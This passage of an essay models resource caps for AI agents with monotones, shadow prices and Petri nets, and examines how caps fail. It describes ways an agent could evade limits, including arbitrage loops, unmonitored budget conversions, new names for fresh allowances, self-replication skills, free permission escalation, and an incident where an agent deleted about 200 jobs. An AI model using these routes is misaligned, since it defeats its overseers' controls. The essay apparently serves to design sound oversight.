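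Recent engineering work sets a budget for each resource. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a monitor adds up how much an agent has used of each resource, divides each total by that resource's budget, and tracks the largest fraction. If an agent has used 40% of its money and 80% of its computing time, the largest fraction is 80%, which might trigger a warning. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) represents computing resources as an ordered commutative monoid, the structure from the general theory, and lets an agent act only if it has enough resources for the action.

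Nobody seems to have published a worked-out account of conversion-proof limits for AI agents. The argument below uses standard mathematics but doesn't come from an existing proposal. It assumes the supervisor knows every conversion available to the agent.

### Every conversion-proof cap is a cap on a monotone

A *cap* is a rule that allows certain holdings and forbids all others. It is *conversion-proof* if no sequence of available conversions leads from an allowed holding to a forbidden one. In symbols, if the cap allows x and x ≽ y, then it also allows y.

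A cap is conversion-proof exactly when there are a monotone M and a number k such that the allowed holdings are those with M(x) ≤ k. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose that the cap has this form. If it allows x and x ≽ y, then M(y) ≤ M(x) ≤ k, so it also allows y.
2. Suppose that the cap is conversion-proof. Let M(x) be 0 if the cap allows x and 1 if it forbids x. If x ≽ y and M(x) = 0, then the cap allows y as well, so M(y) = 0. If M(x) = 1, then M(y) can't be higher. So M is a monotone, and the cap allows exactly the holdings with M(x) ≤ 0.

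The monotone in the second half doesn't help design a cap, since it only restates which holdings the cap allows. But the theorem does mean that a supervisor who wants a conversion-proof cap need only consider monotones. A cap can also combine several monotones. The rules M₁ ≤ k₁ and M₂ ≤ k₂ are together equivalent to the single rule max(M₁ − k₁, M₂ − k₂) ≤ 0, and this maximum is also a monotone.

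The supervisor usually starts with an outcome to prevent, such as the agent getting more than five hours of human labour. The loosest conversion-proof cap that prevents this allows a holding x exactly when everything the agent can convert x into stays within the limit. The supervisor therefore has to limit what Gonda and Spekkens call the yield of x, which here is the largest amount of labour the agent can get from x.

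With a conversion-proof cap, the supervisor only has to check what the agent starts with and what it later receives from outside. Any other cap also requires someone to watch the agent's trades.

### Three separate caps that don't work

Suppose an agent can hold money, hours on a GPU (a processor used for AI computing) and hours of work from human contractors. The following conversions are available, with invented prices:

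- $2 buys 1 GPU-hour.
- 1 GPU-hour sells for $1.50.
- $20 buys 1 contractor-hour.
- 8 GPU-hours buy 1 contractor-hour, from an agency that accepts computing time as payment.

The agent can carry out any fraction of a conversion. Its supervisor sets separate caps of $100, 50 GPU-hours and 5 contractor-hours, and the agent starts with the full amount of each.

The cheapest way to hire a contractor for an hour is to buy 8 GPU-hours for $16 and trade them to the agency, which is $4 less than the direct price. The agent can spend its $100 on 50 more GPU-hours and trade all 100 GPU-hours for 12.5 contractor-hours. Added to the 5 it already has, that makes 17.5 contractor-hours, 3.5 times the cap.

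If the supervisor refuses any trade that would leave the agent with more than 5 contractor-hours, the agent can use the hours as it goes:

| Step | Money | GPU-hours | Contractor-hours held | Contractor-hours used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Use 5 hours, then trade 40 GPU-hours for 5 more | $100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Use 5 hours, then buy 30 GPU-hours | $40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
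| Trade 40 GPU-hours for 5 hours | $40 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Use 5 hours, then buy 20 GPU-hours | $0 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Trade 20 GPU-hours for 2.5 hours and use them | $0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |

The agent never holds more than the caps allow, yet it gets 17.5 hours of work. A monitor that adds up consumption, like the one in *Agent Contracts*, would detect this at the sixth hour, provided it can observe every hour the contractors work.

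### One cap on a weighted sum

Now let m be the agent's money in dollars, c its GPU-hours and h its contractor-hours, and replace the three caps with one:

m/16 + c/8 + h ≤ 5.

The left side is the value of the holding in contractor-hours, with a dollar worth 1/16 and a GPU-hour worth 1/8. No conversion raises it:

| Conversion | Value given up | Value received |
|---|---|---|
| $2 into 1 GPU-hour | 0.125 | 0.125 |
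| 1 GPU-hour into $1.50 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| $20 into 1 contractor-hour | 1.25 | 1 |
| 8 GPU-hours into 1 contractor-hour | 1 | 1 |

The sum is therefore an additive monotone, and the cap is conversion-proof. An agent that starts within the cap can never hold more than 5 contractor-hours at once. It also can't get more than 5 in total by using some and then getting more, because each hour it uses lowers the sum by one.

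The old starting point of $100, 50 GPU-hours and 5 contractor-hours has a value of 6.25 + 6.25 + 5 = 17.5, which is the number of contractor-hours the agent could get from it. The same is true of every other holding, because buying GPU-hours and trading them with the agency loses no value. The joint cap is therefore the loosest conversion-proof cap that keeps the agent to 5 contractor-hours.

The joint cap is still much tighter than the separate caps, which require each of m/100, c/50 and h/5 to be at most 1. The joint cap requires m/80 + c/40 + h/5 to be at most 1. The agent may hold up to $80, 40 GPU-hours or 5 contractor-hours, or a mixture such as $40 and 20 GPU-hours, so it can't have $100 even if it needs the money for a harmless purpose.

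### How to find the weights

Let a contractor-hour have the price 1, a dollar the price p and a GPU-hour the price q. If no conversion may raise the value of a holding, the prices have to meet four conditions:

- 2p ≥ q, because $2 buys a GPU-hour
- q ≥ 1.5p, because a GPU-hour sells for $1.50
- 20p ≥ 1, because $20 buys a contractor-hour
- 8q ≥ 1, because 8 GPU-hours buy a contractor-hour

The last condition gives q ≥ 1/8, and the first then gives p ≥ 1/16. The lowest values, p = 1/16 and q = 1/8, also satisfy the other two conditions, so the cap uses them as its weights.

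Higher prices can also satisfy the conditions. With p = 1/10 and q = 1/5, the old starting point has a value of 10 + 10 + 5 = 25. This is a correct upper limit on the contractor-hours the agent can get, but not the lowest one.

*Linear programming* is the general method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The agent's problem is to choose how much of each conversion to carry out to get the most contractor-hours without overspending its money or GPU-hours. The supervisor's problem is to choose prices that meet the four conditions and give the agent's holding the lowest total value. At any prices that meet the conditions, that total value is an upper limit on what the agent can achieve. The *duality theorem* of linear programming adds that the agent's highest result equals the supervisor's lowest limit, if the supervisor's problem has a solution.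 Here both are 17.5, so neither can be improved. Fritz's formula for conversion rates has the same form, since it takes the lowest of the limits that additive monotones set.

Computers can solve linear programs with many thousands of resources and conversions, so a supervisor can recalculate the prices whenever the list changes. Suppose, for example, that the agency stops accepting computing time. The condition 8q ≥ 1 disappears, the lowest prices become p = 1/20 and q = 3/40, and the cap becomes

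m/20 + 3c/40 + h ≤ 5.

The agent may now hold $100, or about 67 GPU-hours. A supervisor who can block a conversion can therefore let the agent hold more without raising the limit on contractor-hours.

Economists call such weights *shadow prices*, because they measure how much the best possible result would improve with one more unit of a resource. An extra dollar lets the agent get another 1/16 of a contractor-hour. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses shadow prices to divide a resource among several AI agents. In Qian's model, each additional unit of a resource is worth less to an agent than the one before, and an agent with budget E whose goals have total weight K has the shadow price K/E. If two agents have weights 3 and 1 and start with 30 units each, their shadow prices are 0.1 and about 0.033. They trade until their shadow prices are equal, at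 45 and 15 units.

Qian also tested prices as a way to assign tasks to language models. When the amount of text the models could process was limited, the method did as well as good hand-tuned rules. When computing was limited, it beat a method that ignored cost but did no better than an engineer who took cost into account. These prices direct resources to where they are most useful, whereas a supervisor who wants a cap uses prices to find the most that an agent could get from what it has.

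### A loop that makes a profit

Suppose the price for selling a GPU-hour rises from $1.50 to $2.50. The agent can now buy one for $2 and sell it for a 50-cent profit. If it starts with $100 and trades all its money each round, its money grows by 25% each time and passes $1 million after 42 rounds.

No price list can limit this. The conditions are now 2p ≥ q and q ≥ 2.5p, which together require 2p ≥ 2.5p. So p must be 0, but then 20p ≥ 1 fails. In general, either there is a list of non-negative prices that gives a contractor-hour a positive price and at which no conversion increases the total value of the agent's holdings, or some combination of conversions yields extra contractor-hours and leaves the agent with no less of anything else. This either-or result is another form of linear-programming duality. Economists call the profitable combination *arbitrage*.

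The theorem about monotones still applies, but the supervisor now has very few caps to choose from. A conversion-proof cap that allows any money or GPU time at all now has to allow unlimited money, GPU time and contractor time. The supervisor could still allow up to 5 contractor-hours and nothing else, since the agent can't convert contractor-hours into anything else.

The second law of thermodynamics forbids the loop of two engines in Carnot's argument, but no such law forbids a similar loop in trade. Every profitable business turns money into goods and the goods into more money, and people may well want an AI agent to do the same. The supervisor then has to find out what keeps the loop from running forever.

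### Pricing the opportunity to sell

One likely answer is that only so many buyers will pay $2.50. We can treat each of these opportunities as a resource, a *selling slot*, and write t for the number the agent has. Selling a GPU-hour now uses up a slot:

1 GPU-hour + 1 slot → $2.50.

A suitable price for a slot is 1/32, half the price of a dollar, because one trip around the loop earns 50 cents. The sale then gives up 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32 and receives 2.5/16 = 5/32, so it no longer raises the total. The other conversions don't involve slots, and the cap

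m/16 + c/8 + h + t/32 ≤ 5

is conversion-proof again. An agent with $64 and 32 slots, for example, is exactly at the limit. It can buy 32 GPU-hours, sell them for $80, use that to buy 40 GPU-hours, and exchange these for 5 contractor-hours. The price of 1/32 is also the lowest that works. If it were any lower, the cap would allow some holdings that can become more than 5 contractor-hours.

As with the budgets in Wang's process tensors, the limit fails if someone refills the supply of slots. If ten new buyers appear every day, the agent gains 10/32 of a contractor-hour in value each day, or 5 contractor-hours in 16 days. The supervisor therefore has to count new slots as income, just like new money.

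Slots must also be scarce in practice, because writing t into the formula does not by itself stop an agent from selling more. If buyers are plentiful, the supervisor can make slots scarce by approving only a certain number of sales.

### Harmless holdings that a price cap forbids

A price cap can forbid holdings from which the agent could never exceed the limit. For example, 320 selling slots have a value of 10, twice what the cap allows. But an agent with only slots can't use them, because it has no GPU-hours to sell and no money to buy any. With even one cent, it could start the loop and use up all the slots over many rounds. The cent works like the small seed in Fritz's theorem. Additive monotones also hold when the agent can borrow a catalyst, so they can't reflect that this agent has nobody to borrow a cent from.

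A similar problem arises under the original four conversions if GPU-hours and contractor-hours come only in whole numbers. An agent with 5 contractor-hours and $15 has a value of about 5.94, so the cap forbids its holding. But the agent can't get a sixth contractor-hour, because $15 buys only 7 GPU-hours and the agency wants 8 for each contractor-hour.

In this example the supervisor can change the limit from "at most 5" to "less than 6", because a holding can become 6 whole contractor-hours exactly when it is worth 6 or more.

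That solution doesn't always exist. Suppose another agency offers a contractor-hour for 8 loyalty points, which the agent can't exchange for anything else. Consider three holdings, each with 5 contractor-hours:

| Also holds | Can it get a sixth contractor-hour? |
|---|---|
| $16 | Yes |
| 8 points | Yes |
| $15 and 7 points | No |

To forbid the $16 and the 8 points, a price cap must price each of them above the value it leaves after the 5 contractor-hours. Then $15 is worth more than 15/16 of that remaining value and 7 points are worth more than 7/8 of it, so together they exceed it. Every price cap that forbids the dangerous holdings therefore also forbids the harmless one. With more currencies that can't be combined, an agent could have almost enough of each to buy a contractor-hour and seem to have many hours' worth of resources, while being unable to hire anyone.

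The exact cap avoids this, but it isn't additive. Two agents with $8 each can't get a contractor-hour separately, but they can if they pool their money. A supervisor therefore has to recalculate the exact cap whenever holdings are combined. Under a price cap, the supervisor can just add the values of the two holdings.

### Checking whole units exactly

Computer scientists have studied exact checks of this kind in work on *Petri nets*, which Carl Adam Petri introduced in the 1960s. A Petri net has a *place* for each type of resource, and the number of *tokens* in a place is the number of units held. A *transition* converts resources in whole units by removing certain tokens and adding others. A *place invariant* is a price list that gives the same total before and after every transition.

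To check whether an agent could exceed 5 contractor-hours, the supervisor has to know whether the agent can reach a holding with at least 6, whatever else is left over. This is the *coverability* problem. The supervisor can solve it by working backwards. To have 6 contractor-hours after the next conversion, the agent must have 6 already, or 5 and $20, or 5 and 8 GPU-hours. One conversion earlier, it could have had 5 contractor-hours, 7 GPU-hours and $2, and so on. At each stage the supervisor drops every holding that contains another one on the list, since having more never hurts the agent.

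A theorem called Dickson's lemma implies that this procedure always ends. For the original four conversions, with money in steps of 50 cents, the final list has 175 holdings. The exact cap forbids any holding that contains at least one holding on this list. So even when no price list is exact, a supervisor can in principle write down the exact cap as a finite list.

But the list can be far too long to use. Richard Lipton proved in 1976 that any method for solving the coverability problem needs, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net. Charles Rackoff proved two years later that exponential memory is also enough. Lipton's proof uses nets of modest size in which the agent can reach the target, but only after about 2^(2ⁿ) steps. For n = 10, that number has 309 digits. No agent would run long enough to complete such a route, but the exact test has to take it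 into account.

Some rules require an even harder check. If the agent must never empty a reserve account, the supervisor needs to know whether the balance can reach exactly zero. Knowing that it can reach at least a certain amount doesn't help. Questions about exact amounts belong to the *reachability* problem. Ernst Mayr showed in 1981 that a program can always solve it, but its difficulty remained unknown until 2021, when Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, and independently Jérôme Leroux, proved that the time required can grow as fast as the Ackermann function. This function eventually exceeds 2ⁿ, 2^(2ⁿ) and every taller tower of exponents of a fixed height. Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz had already shown that the time required doesn't grow any faster than that.

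If conversions can depend on what the agent doesn't have, such as a discount for customers with no computing time left, no program can answer either question in every case. With enough such rules, an agent's holdings can imitate the memory of any computer, which leads back to the halting problem that Fritz used for his Turing machines. A price cap still works if the supervisor treats the discount as always available, because limiting when an agent can use a conversion can't increase what the agent gets out of it.

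## What the model leaves out when the holder is an AI agent

The joint price cap works if the supervisor's list of conversions is complete and the agent gets nothing from outside. In thermodynamics, a law of nature supports the claim that the list is complete, and Alice and Bob's laboratories keep outsiders out. An AI agent has no such law or laboratory, so the supervisor has to create these conditions or find a limit that doesn't need them.

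### A list of conversions that grows with skill

What an AI agent can convert depends on what it knows how to do, which its supervisor can only guess. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts such agents with older automatic systems, such as trading programs, whose strategies people wrote in advance. An agent built on a language model works out a course of action after it gets its goal, so nobody has to list the possibilities beforehand.

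A cap can fail if the model omits a single conversion. The joint cap lets the agent hold $80, which buys 40 GPU-hours. The agent can then trade those for 5 contractor-hours. If it finds an agency that trades one contractor-hour for 5 GPU-hours instead of 8, it can turn the same $80 into 8 contractor-hours.

A gradual improvement in skill can also make every price cap fail suddenly. Suppose the agent can attempt small programming jobs that pay $5 for success, and each attempt uses a $2 GPU-hour. With a success rate of 5%, it earns an average of 25 cents per attempt and loses money. At 40% it breaks even, and at 60% it earns an average of $3, a profit of $1. Above 40%, the agent has a profitable loop, which no price list can limit unless jobs are scarce.

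The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured such improvements. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models of late 2023 completed less than 5% of software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 the figure was over 40%.

AISI also has a set of tests, RepliBench, for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing time, which are the conversions a cap most needs to cover. They did worse at copying themselves onto the computers they had obtained and staying there. The tasks are simplified,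 and AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication under real conditions. It also had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

The list can grow even when the AI model stays the same. In late 2024, the best software for helping models use tools and divide up tasks raised their average success rate on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40%.

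The best reply is to fix the list by design. Alice and Bob are limited by how their laboratories are connected, not by a law of nature. A supervisor can similarly put the agent behind a gateway, a program that receives all the agent's requests and passes on only certain kinds. Foster points out that an agent's interfaces, permissions and computing power limit what it can do, however inventive it is. *Agent Contracts* lists the permitted skills in each contract, so that an agent hired to analyse data can't make payments even if it has access to a payment service.

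*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an incident at the AI company Anthropic, where Malhotra is an engineer, in which an agent had no such restriction. The agent was cleaning up unused computing jobs with Malhotra's credentials, so it could do everything he could. A faulty filter selected every job instead of a few, and the agent deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, affecting some 20 engineers. Malhotra reports that a written instruction to an agent works about 80% of the time, whereas a gateway can refuse every request that exceeds a limit.

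A gateway controls only what the agent requests, not everything it can cause. For example, an email that the gateway allows may persuade someone to buy something for the agent. The gateway is also software, and a skilled agent might break it. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its earlier estimate of 8 months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) adds that two newer models were well above both trends. A gateway that one model failed to break therefore needs to be tested again with the next model.

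### Things that an agent can copy

An agent can give someone a program and still have it, which isn't true of a dollar. Software and knowledge are therefore close to quality-like, so an additive monotone can't assign them a positive value.

But a program with a price of zero can still help an agent exceed a limit. Suppose a script finds GPU-hours for $1.60 instead of $2. With the script, $80 buys 50 GPU-hours, which can be exchanged for 6.25 contractor-hours, above the limit of 5. The script is a catalyst, like the saw and hammer in Fritz's example.

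The supervisor could set prices as if the agent already had the script. The most money the agent could hold would then fall from $80 to $64, even if it never found the script. Or the supervisor could keep the script away from the agent. This has to work every time, because a script, unlike a hammer, can still be used after it's returned if the borrower remembers it. A supervisor can erase an AI agent's memory, unlike a person's, but that doesn't remove any copies the agent has saved elsewhere.

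A model that copies itself still needs processors and electricity for each copy, so a cap on the copies' total GPU-hours limits how much they can do. Similarly, copying the password to a bank account doesn't copy the money in it. The supervisor can often leave copyable things out of the sum and count the scarce resources they depend on.

Capping an AI agent requires all its copies to share one budget. Malhotra warns that if agents state their own names in their requests, an agent that has used up its allowance can get another by taking a new name. In his team's system, the gateway adds the agent's name to each request, and any job the agent starts inherits that name.

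Counting what an agent's copies use doesn't work for permissions. One password to a confidential file is enough to read it, and a second copy adds nothing, so the supervisor needs a rule about which permissions an agent may have rather than how many.

### Gifts, loans and other agents

People and other agents can give an agent things it couldn't have made from its own holdings. If a donor gives the agent $20 whenever it asks, any holding x can become x plus $20, so every additive monotone must assign $20 a value of at most zero. Since $20 buys a contractor-hour, a contractor-hour can't have a positive value either, so no price cap can limit contractor-hours.

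Loans cause a similar problem. Fritz counts a debt as a negative holding, so borrowing $1000 leaves an agent's net holdings unchanged. But before the debt is due, the agent can use the money to buy 500 GPU-hours and trade them for 62.5 contractor-hours. A cap therefore has to count borrowed money without subtracting the debt.

Agents can also pool their holdings, so two agents that are each allowed 5 contractor-hours can put 10 into one task. If the cap is additive, the supervisor can easily prevent this by setting a single cap for the whole group. Trades and gifts between members don't raise the total, so the supervisor only needs to count what comes from outside the group.

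An increasing share of an agent's actions may cross that boundary. AISI classified over 1,000 public servers that give AI agents access to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new servers let agents take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that the servers worked as claimed.

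Unlike payments into an account, favours may leave no record. If someone spends an afternoon on the agent's problem for free, the agent gains several hours of labour that don't appear in any account. AISI found that larger models are better at changing people's minds in conversation, although it tested this on political issues, not requests for help. To limit favours, the supervisor would have to limit whom the agent can contact.

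### Small errors in large accounts

Suppose the agent also manages a company's $10 million cloud account, and the auditors ignore discrepancies below 0.1%. The agent could then divert about $10,000 unnoticed, enough for 625 contractor-hours. As in embezzlement with entangled states, the pool is so large that the withdrawal barely changes it.

Lowering the percentage is unlikely to help, because keeping the error below half a contractor-hour would require the auditors to notice $8 missing from $10 million. The supervisor can instead measure errors in the units of the cap and keep the pool small. If the agent can use only a separate account with $80 in it, it can't take more than $80, however careless the auditors are. Financial records can also be exact to the cent, whereas converting many copies of a quantum state usually leaves a small error.

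Measuring consumption exactly is harder. Language models process text in short pieces called *tokens*, and *Agent Contracts* explains that a monitor can count the tokens a request has used only after the model has finished replying, so it can block the next request but can't stop the current one. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it.

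A monitor can avoid this by reserving the most each request could use before it runs, then releasing whatever it didn't use. If no request can use more than 10,000 tokens, the monitor blocks new ones once fewer than 10,000 are left. The agent then never exceeds its budget, though it may be unable to use the last part of it.

### Spending and holding

In the earlier example, the agent got 17.5 hours of work under three separate caps without ever holding more than 5 contractor-hours. A cap on total use would have stopped it. Let B be the most money an agent may ever spend, and s the amount it has spent so far. The remaining allowance B − s never rises, as long as income from sales doesn't restore it. If the supervisor can see all spending, B − s is therefore a monotone over every conversion, including those the supervisor doesn't know about.

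Such a cap can even stop the profitable loop that no price list could limit. If the agent has $100 and may spend $100 in total, it can buy 50 GPU-hours at $2 and sell them at $2.50. It then has $125 but can't buy anything more.

A spending cap falls short because it counts what the agent paid, not what it got. An agent that spends $100 on electricity has nothing left the next day, while one that spends $100 on a used computer may still have it years later. Gifts don't count toward the spending cap. A cap on holdings would include the computer and any gifts the agent keeps, but it can miss what the agent uses up. The joint price cap limits both what the agent keeps and what it uses up, but only if nothing comes in from outside.

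In practice, many limits refill over time. After the accidental deletions, a neighbouring team at Anthropic capped deletions of each kind per hour. Malhotra estimates that such a cap would have stopped the clean-up after a few tens of jobs. An hourly cap gives people time to notice a problem, but it doesn't limit the total, since 20 deletions an hour add up to 480 a day. The allowance isn't a monotone, because the agent can raise it by waiting. Malhotra therefore adds alarms for unusual activity, and requires a second person's approval when the agent can't undo an action or a mistake would do too much harm.

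### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts*, which appeared in January 2026, opens with a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

The paper's solution is a contract with a *budget vector* (b₁, …, bₙ), which has one entry for each resource. A contract might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 requests to other programs, 10 rounds of work and $5 of outside costs. If cᵢ is the amount of resource i used so far, the contract requires cᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, and it ends when any one budget runs out.

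Each remaining amount bᵢ − cᵢ is a monotone over the actions that the monitor measures, because cumulative use never decreases. But the agent may be able to exchange one budget for another through a service that the monitor doesn't measure. If an outside company charges $1 to process a million tokens, the agent could use its $5 budget to process 5 million tokens, fifty times its token budget, and the monitor would record only the $5.

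Under a conservation rule, the budgets an agent gives to other agents when it delegates work can't add up to more than its own budget for each resource. If an agent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10% in reserve and divides the rest equally among ten helpers, each helper gets 9,000. If one helper needs only 4,000, the remaining 5,000 go back to a common pool for the others. The agent can't gain tokens by creating more helpers, since the total left to the whole group never rises.

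The paper tests the contracts in four experiments with two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it | At most 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, or no token limit and 6 rounds | 3461 tokens on average instead of 34,606; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
| 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence | Delegated budgets, or no limits | No delegated budgets exceeded the total; quality varied less |
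| 50 logic puzzles | No extended reasoning, a little, or a medium amount | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| 24 urgent crisis messages | A quality target and a limit on rounds, or neither | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality |

In the programming experiment, the average run under a contract used only 7% of its token budget, so the token limit can rarely have stopped an agent. The lower limit on rounds and the messages showing agents their remaining budget probably constrained them more. The 7-point drop in problems solved could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

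The agent that used 56,000 tokens was in the research experiment. It exceeded its budget after receiving it, but the conservation rule still held because it applies to the budgets the agents receive. Most of the difference in quality came from a single failed run without a contract.

In the puzzles, more computing time made the same models more skilled, since they solved more when they could use more tokens. Their time limits also rose, from 30 to 60 to 90 seconds, and many attempts under the shortest limit ran out of time. None of the four experiments tested an agent that was trying to get around its budget.

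### A budget that limits the number of steps

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint by Bogdan Banu from July 2026, makes the budget part of the agent's state, as Wang does for quantum processes. The state is a pair (l, r), where l is everything the agent has stored and r is its remaining budget, an element of an ordered commutative monoid. A step that uses an amount c of the budget changes (l, r) to (l′, r − c) if r ≥ c; otherwise, the agent stops.

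If every step uses at least c_min of a budget R that is never refilled, the agent can take at most R/c_min steps. With 100,000 tokens and at least 500 used per step, the limit is 200 steps. For several resources, Banu's theorem requires a single number that falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, and a price list can supply that number.

The budget r is a monotone over all these steps, but the theorem doesn't cover what the agent gains in l. A single step that uses little of the budget could give the agent a password or a valuable contact. The bound also no longer follows if the agent can earn money for its budget or repeat a free step forever. Banu says that a separate argument is then needed to show that the agent stops.

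### Permissions that cost nothing

An agent can stay within every numerical limit and still become able to do more. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give three examples:

- An agent may spend $20 on a computer that can only read data. The price, the order and the delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's permissions.
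- An agent may have one helper. It opens free accounts under four names and gets four helpers without spending anything.
- An agent buys access to a service and gets a refund, but the access still works.

In the last example, the agent starts with a holding x and ends with x + a, where a is the access. So x ≽ x + a, and every additive monotone therefore assigns a value of at most zero to a. A free account has the same effect. No price list can limit access gained in these ways. Zhu and Wang state a similar result for spending limits. However small the limit is, an agent can break some rules about helpers or combinations of permissions without spending anything.

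One proposal is to change which conversions are possible. An intermediary program, the *broker*, receives whatever a provider delivers and quarantines it. The broker checks with the provider what the new resource can actually do and adds this to what the agent can already do. The agent can use the resource only if the combined set of abilities is allowed. Even then, the broker keeps the password and carries out the agent's requests itself. Some cloud companies already do part of this. Amazon, for example, has one permission for starting a computer and another for giving it a particular set of rights.

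The rule that the broker applies must be *downward closed*, meaning that if it allows a collection of permissions, it also allows any smaller or weaker collection. Such a rule is a conversion-proof cap when the only free operation is giving things up, but not when agents can also buy things and open accounts, because a new permission can take an allowed collection over the limit. The broker blocks exactly the steps that would exceed the limit, so the rule is conversion-proof over the remaining steps and is therefore a cap on a monotone. This works only because the broker checks every new permission.

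The rule can also depend on combinations. For example, an agent might be allowed either to read confidential data or to publish on the internet, but not both. Counting each permission as 3 toward a cap of 5 would forbid the combination, but it would also forbid two copies of the permission to read, which are no more dangerous than one.

To deal with false names, the broker traces each account to whoever controls it, so four helpers under four names count as four. A refund changes only the record of payments, and the permission still counts until reliable evidence shows that nobody can use it any more.

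Zhu and Wang prove that these protections work if every acquisition and use goes through the broker, the provider's information is reliable, and the broker can tell who controls each account. Their proof does not cover hidden resources or people whom the agent tricks into helping. They also limit the system to services whose possible results are known in advance, because in a general model of access rights no program can always decide whether someone could ever obtain a given right.

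In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The sequences were prepared in advance, which makes them an easier test than an agent that looks for gaps. Zhu and Wang also checked 32 units of material from five outside sources for the information the broker needs, and no unit supplied all of it.
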